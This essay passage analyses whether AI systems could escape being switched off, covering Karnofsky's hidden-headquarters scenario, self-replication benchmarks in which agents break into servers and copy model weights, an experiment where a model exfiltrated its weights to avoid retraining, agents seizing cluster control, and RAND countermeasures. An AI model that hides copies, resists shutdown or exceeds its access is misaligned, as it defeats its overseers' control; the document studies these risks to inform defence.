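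Experience so far supports them. In July 2026, AISI discovered that its agents had turned on outsiders and contained them within about an hour. Engineers have so far limited such incidents by switching the models off, according to *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an article on the Albanian news site Albeu that relays a TechCrunch report. But AISI's staff knew which machines to stop because the agents were running on its own systems. They would have had far more trouble stopping copies on machines they didn't know about.

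### Karnofsky's reply

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes how a large population of hostile AIs might avoid being switched off. They would need a "headquarters", property where they could run servers without interference. People could rent it for them, knowingly or not, and to outsiders it might look like a firm that trades shares by computer. The AIs could also stay on their developer's servers and pretend to do ordinary work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, he thinks governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

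He also expects people to rely on AIs throughout the economy by then. If those AIs sided with the headquarters, people could shut them down but would lose the work the AIs did.

Karnofsky calls this account "necessarily speculative", and some parts are more speculative than others. AI companies already run their models in many data centres, and people already do paid work for AI agents. But a company that runs a model in ten data centres can stop it in all ten from one office, so running in many locations protects an AI only if different people control them. Faking ordinary work for months would be far harder than producing the small falsified records that METR found after the Hugging Face attack, and no AI has held property that the authorities were afraid to enter.

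### How large a machine a copy needs

Some critics answer that a very capable AI couldn't hide anywhere, because it needs a data centre. The size of the model gives a rough check. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run it:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. Engineers can often halve that by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

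| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte each | Chips needed, at 80 gigabytes per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 14 |

A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. Mistral Large 4 would just fit, with little room for the data a model keeps in memory during a long task. Eight of the newer B200 chips have more room, with about 1.4 terabytes. One copy of a very large model therefore needs only one expensive machine, not a whole data centre. Such a machine can draw about ten kilowatts, so it needs better wiring and cooling than most homes have, but thousands of companies and universities own something similar. The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may be several times larger.

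Running thousands of copies is much harder to hide. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two of Nvidia's older H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. Sixteen chips, enough for one copy of Mistral Large 4, would cost roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. A thousand such sets would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year and draw about as much power as a small town. There can be more agents than copies, because a server can work on many tasks at once with a single set of weights. Even so, an army of the size Karnofsky calculates would fill many of the world's largest data centres.

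Training a more capable successor is even less feasible. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. Sixteen of them would manage about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year, so a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take them about 5,000 years. A hidden copy could still improve its tools or slightly adjust its weights, which takes far less computation.

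An AI might instead try to spread itself over thousands of home computers, each holding part of the model. The computers would have to pass intermediate results to one another over slow connections for every token. In 2022, a volunteer project called Petals ran a model with 176 billion parameters this way at about one token per second. That is fast enough to write an email but very slow for an agent that has to read thousands of pages. The system also has to keep working whenever somebody turns off a computer.

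The hardware limit is therefore a good argument against a vast hidden population of AIs, but not against a single hidden copy. The argument also gets weaker as small models improve.

### What researchers have measured

To escape its operator's off switch, an AI would have to get its weights onto another machine and keep them running there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills this requires. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

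Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto a new machine and to keep their access to it. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. Success at separate tasks can make a model look closer to escaping than it is. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). AISI therefore treats failure on the tests as evidence that a model can't copy itself, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can.

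Five months later, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a second server, move a model's weights and software there, and start a copy that answered questions. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT couldn't copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead.

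| Agent | Weights it copied | Working copies | Attempts without a refusal | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 (6%) | 36 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 (81%) | 36 | 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 (33%) | 36 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 (19%) | 47 | 124 |
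| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 (33%) | 48 | 59 |

The percentages exclude attempts the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, as did the larger Qwen model when asked to copy itself. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that rewording the request could avoid a refusal.

In one longer run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and gave no further help. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Switching off the Canadian server at that point would have left three copies running.

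The researchers made these targets much easier than real ones. Each server had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and it stored the password the agent needed where an intruder could find it. The agent also didn't have to find a server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips and are easy to break into.

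The number of copies would tend to grow only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removed it. A copy that makes *n* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, makes *np* new copies on average, so *np* must be greater than 1. In another chain of copies, the success rate at the third step was 6%, so each copy would need at least 17 attempts. At a success rate of 33%, each would need at least four.

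An AI could copy itself much faster than companies usually detect intruders. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for detection. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240, so the population could grow even if only one attempt in 200 succeeded. But this assumes that each copy could find 240 suitable servers. The owner of a server full of expensive chips might also notice within hours that something else was using them.

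An AI that rented its servers would need a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity, and the models in AISI's tests had trouble with identity checks, so it might do better to stay where it was. Albeu quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, as saying that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside systems that people have already set up to run powerful models. Copying within an AI company's own data centre is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters in July. But an AI company could easily switch off a copy in its own data centre once somebody found it, because the company controls the hardware.

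These experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, not whether it would try unasked. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. Some models have done it under artificial conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A person could also deliberately release a self-copying agent, in which case it would matter much less whether the model would copy itself unasked.

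### Small programs that outlived the clean-up

Ordinary malicious software has survived attempts to remove it for decades. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had already released a fix for the weakness it used. Security companies, network operators and governments worked together against it, but it was still on about 400,000 machines in 2015. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented out, came back in November 2021, ten months after police in several countries had taken over its servers.

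Neither Conficker nor Emotet was intelligent. Conficker survived because it was on many machines whose owners never updated them, and Emotet returned because people rebuilt it. These cases suggest that people don't always find and remove every copy of a harmful program.

It's less clear that an AI could survive as Conficker did. Conficker took up less than a megabyte and ran on almost any office computer. The Qwen model that Air and colleagues used took up about 119 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much, and needed two specialised chips. Conficker's survival was also of little use to its makers, because defenders had blocked most of the addresses from which it could receive orders. An AI can make its own decisions, so it might not need such orders.

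*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL, describes Anthropic's research on whether AI could spread through household devices, which are often badly protected. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly.

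A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and most smart ovens and television boxes have only a few gigabytes of memory. The Reuters report says replicators that carry their own weights would come slightly later, which suggests that the first replicators would rely on a model on a server elsewhere. If so, whoever ran that server could disable all the infected ovens at once by cutting off access to the model. An AI would lose this weakness only when a useful model fitted on the device itself, or when it had so many servers that nobody could find them all.

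### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for a short-notice US response to a catastrophically dangerous AI with copies around the world.

| Option | Harm to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below | Power and communications fail over huge areas, and other nuclear powers may retaliate | Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody knows how much equipment would survive |
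| Shutting down the internet | Banking, public safety and other essential services break down | Traffic can take other routes, and existing copies keep running |
| Releasing AI tools that take over the rogue AI's computing power or delete it | The tools could themselves get out of control | Nobody has built them, and the rogue AI might defeat them |

Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse across the mainland United States. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows would reduce the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so a data centre might be damaged less than the surrounding power grid. The pulse would then have crippled the equipment people needed to fight the AI.

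The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks disconnecting everything in time would be physically impossible. People would also have to organise the rest of the clean-up without the internet.

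He considers AI tools relatively more promising. Defenders could run theirs openly in the best data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on computing power from machines it had broken into. However, restrictions that kept a tool under human control might also make it too weak to win.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention and advance planning between countries matter most. This supports Karnofsky less than it first appears to, because Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because he was looking for options with global reach. He says cutting the power would probably be better than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse if authorities know which buildings to target.

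People trying to switch off an AI would know many of the buildings where it could be running, because chip makers have customer records and power companies know who uses tens of megawatts. An AI that needed thousands of large servers could run in few places. One that could run on scattered single machines would be harder to find but less capable. That trade-off protects people for now, but perhaps not for long. In Air and colleagues' test, a model that fits on one chip did as well as GPT-5.4, which had come out two months before they published.

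### Who would give the order

Somebody also has to decide to switch the system off, perhaps before anyone is sure that it is dangerous. Suppose the alarm is correct with probability *p*, the shutdown would work with probability *e*, success would prevent harm of size *H*, and ordering the shutdown would itself cause harm of size *C*. The shutdown is worth ordering if *peH* is greater than *C*.

In an invented case where *H* is $100 billion and *e* is 50%, closing one data centre for $100 million makes sense if there is at least a 0.2% chance that the alarm is correct. Cutting off a country's internet at a cost of $20 billion makes sense only if the chance is above 40%. Officials might need days to become that confident, and the AI could spread in the meantime. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI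 agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was responsible.

People may also resist a shutdown because they like the system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had given in to the earlier protests when doing so was easy, but this time it went ahead despite more protests, because few customers were affected. Users would probably have given up GPT-4o more readily if they had thought it threatened their lives, but nobody believed it was about to attack anyone.

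Attachment to AI is nevertheless common enough to matter. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts rose sharply in an online community of its users, and some described withdrawal symptoms.

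Hospitals and banks that relied on AI would have more practical reasons to keep it running. If a hospital used it to schedule operations and order medicines, switching it off could harm patients that same day, while the danger from leaving it on might still be only a suspicion. The hospital might hesitate, which would benefit the AI without it threatening anyone. Organisations can make a shutdown less harmful by keeping staff who know how to work without the system, like the engineers who restored Ukraine's power by hand in 2015.
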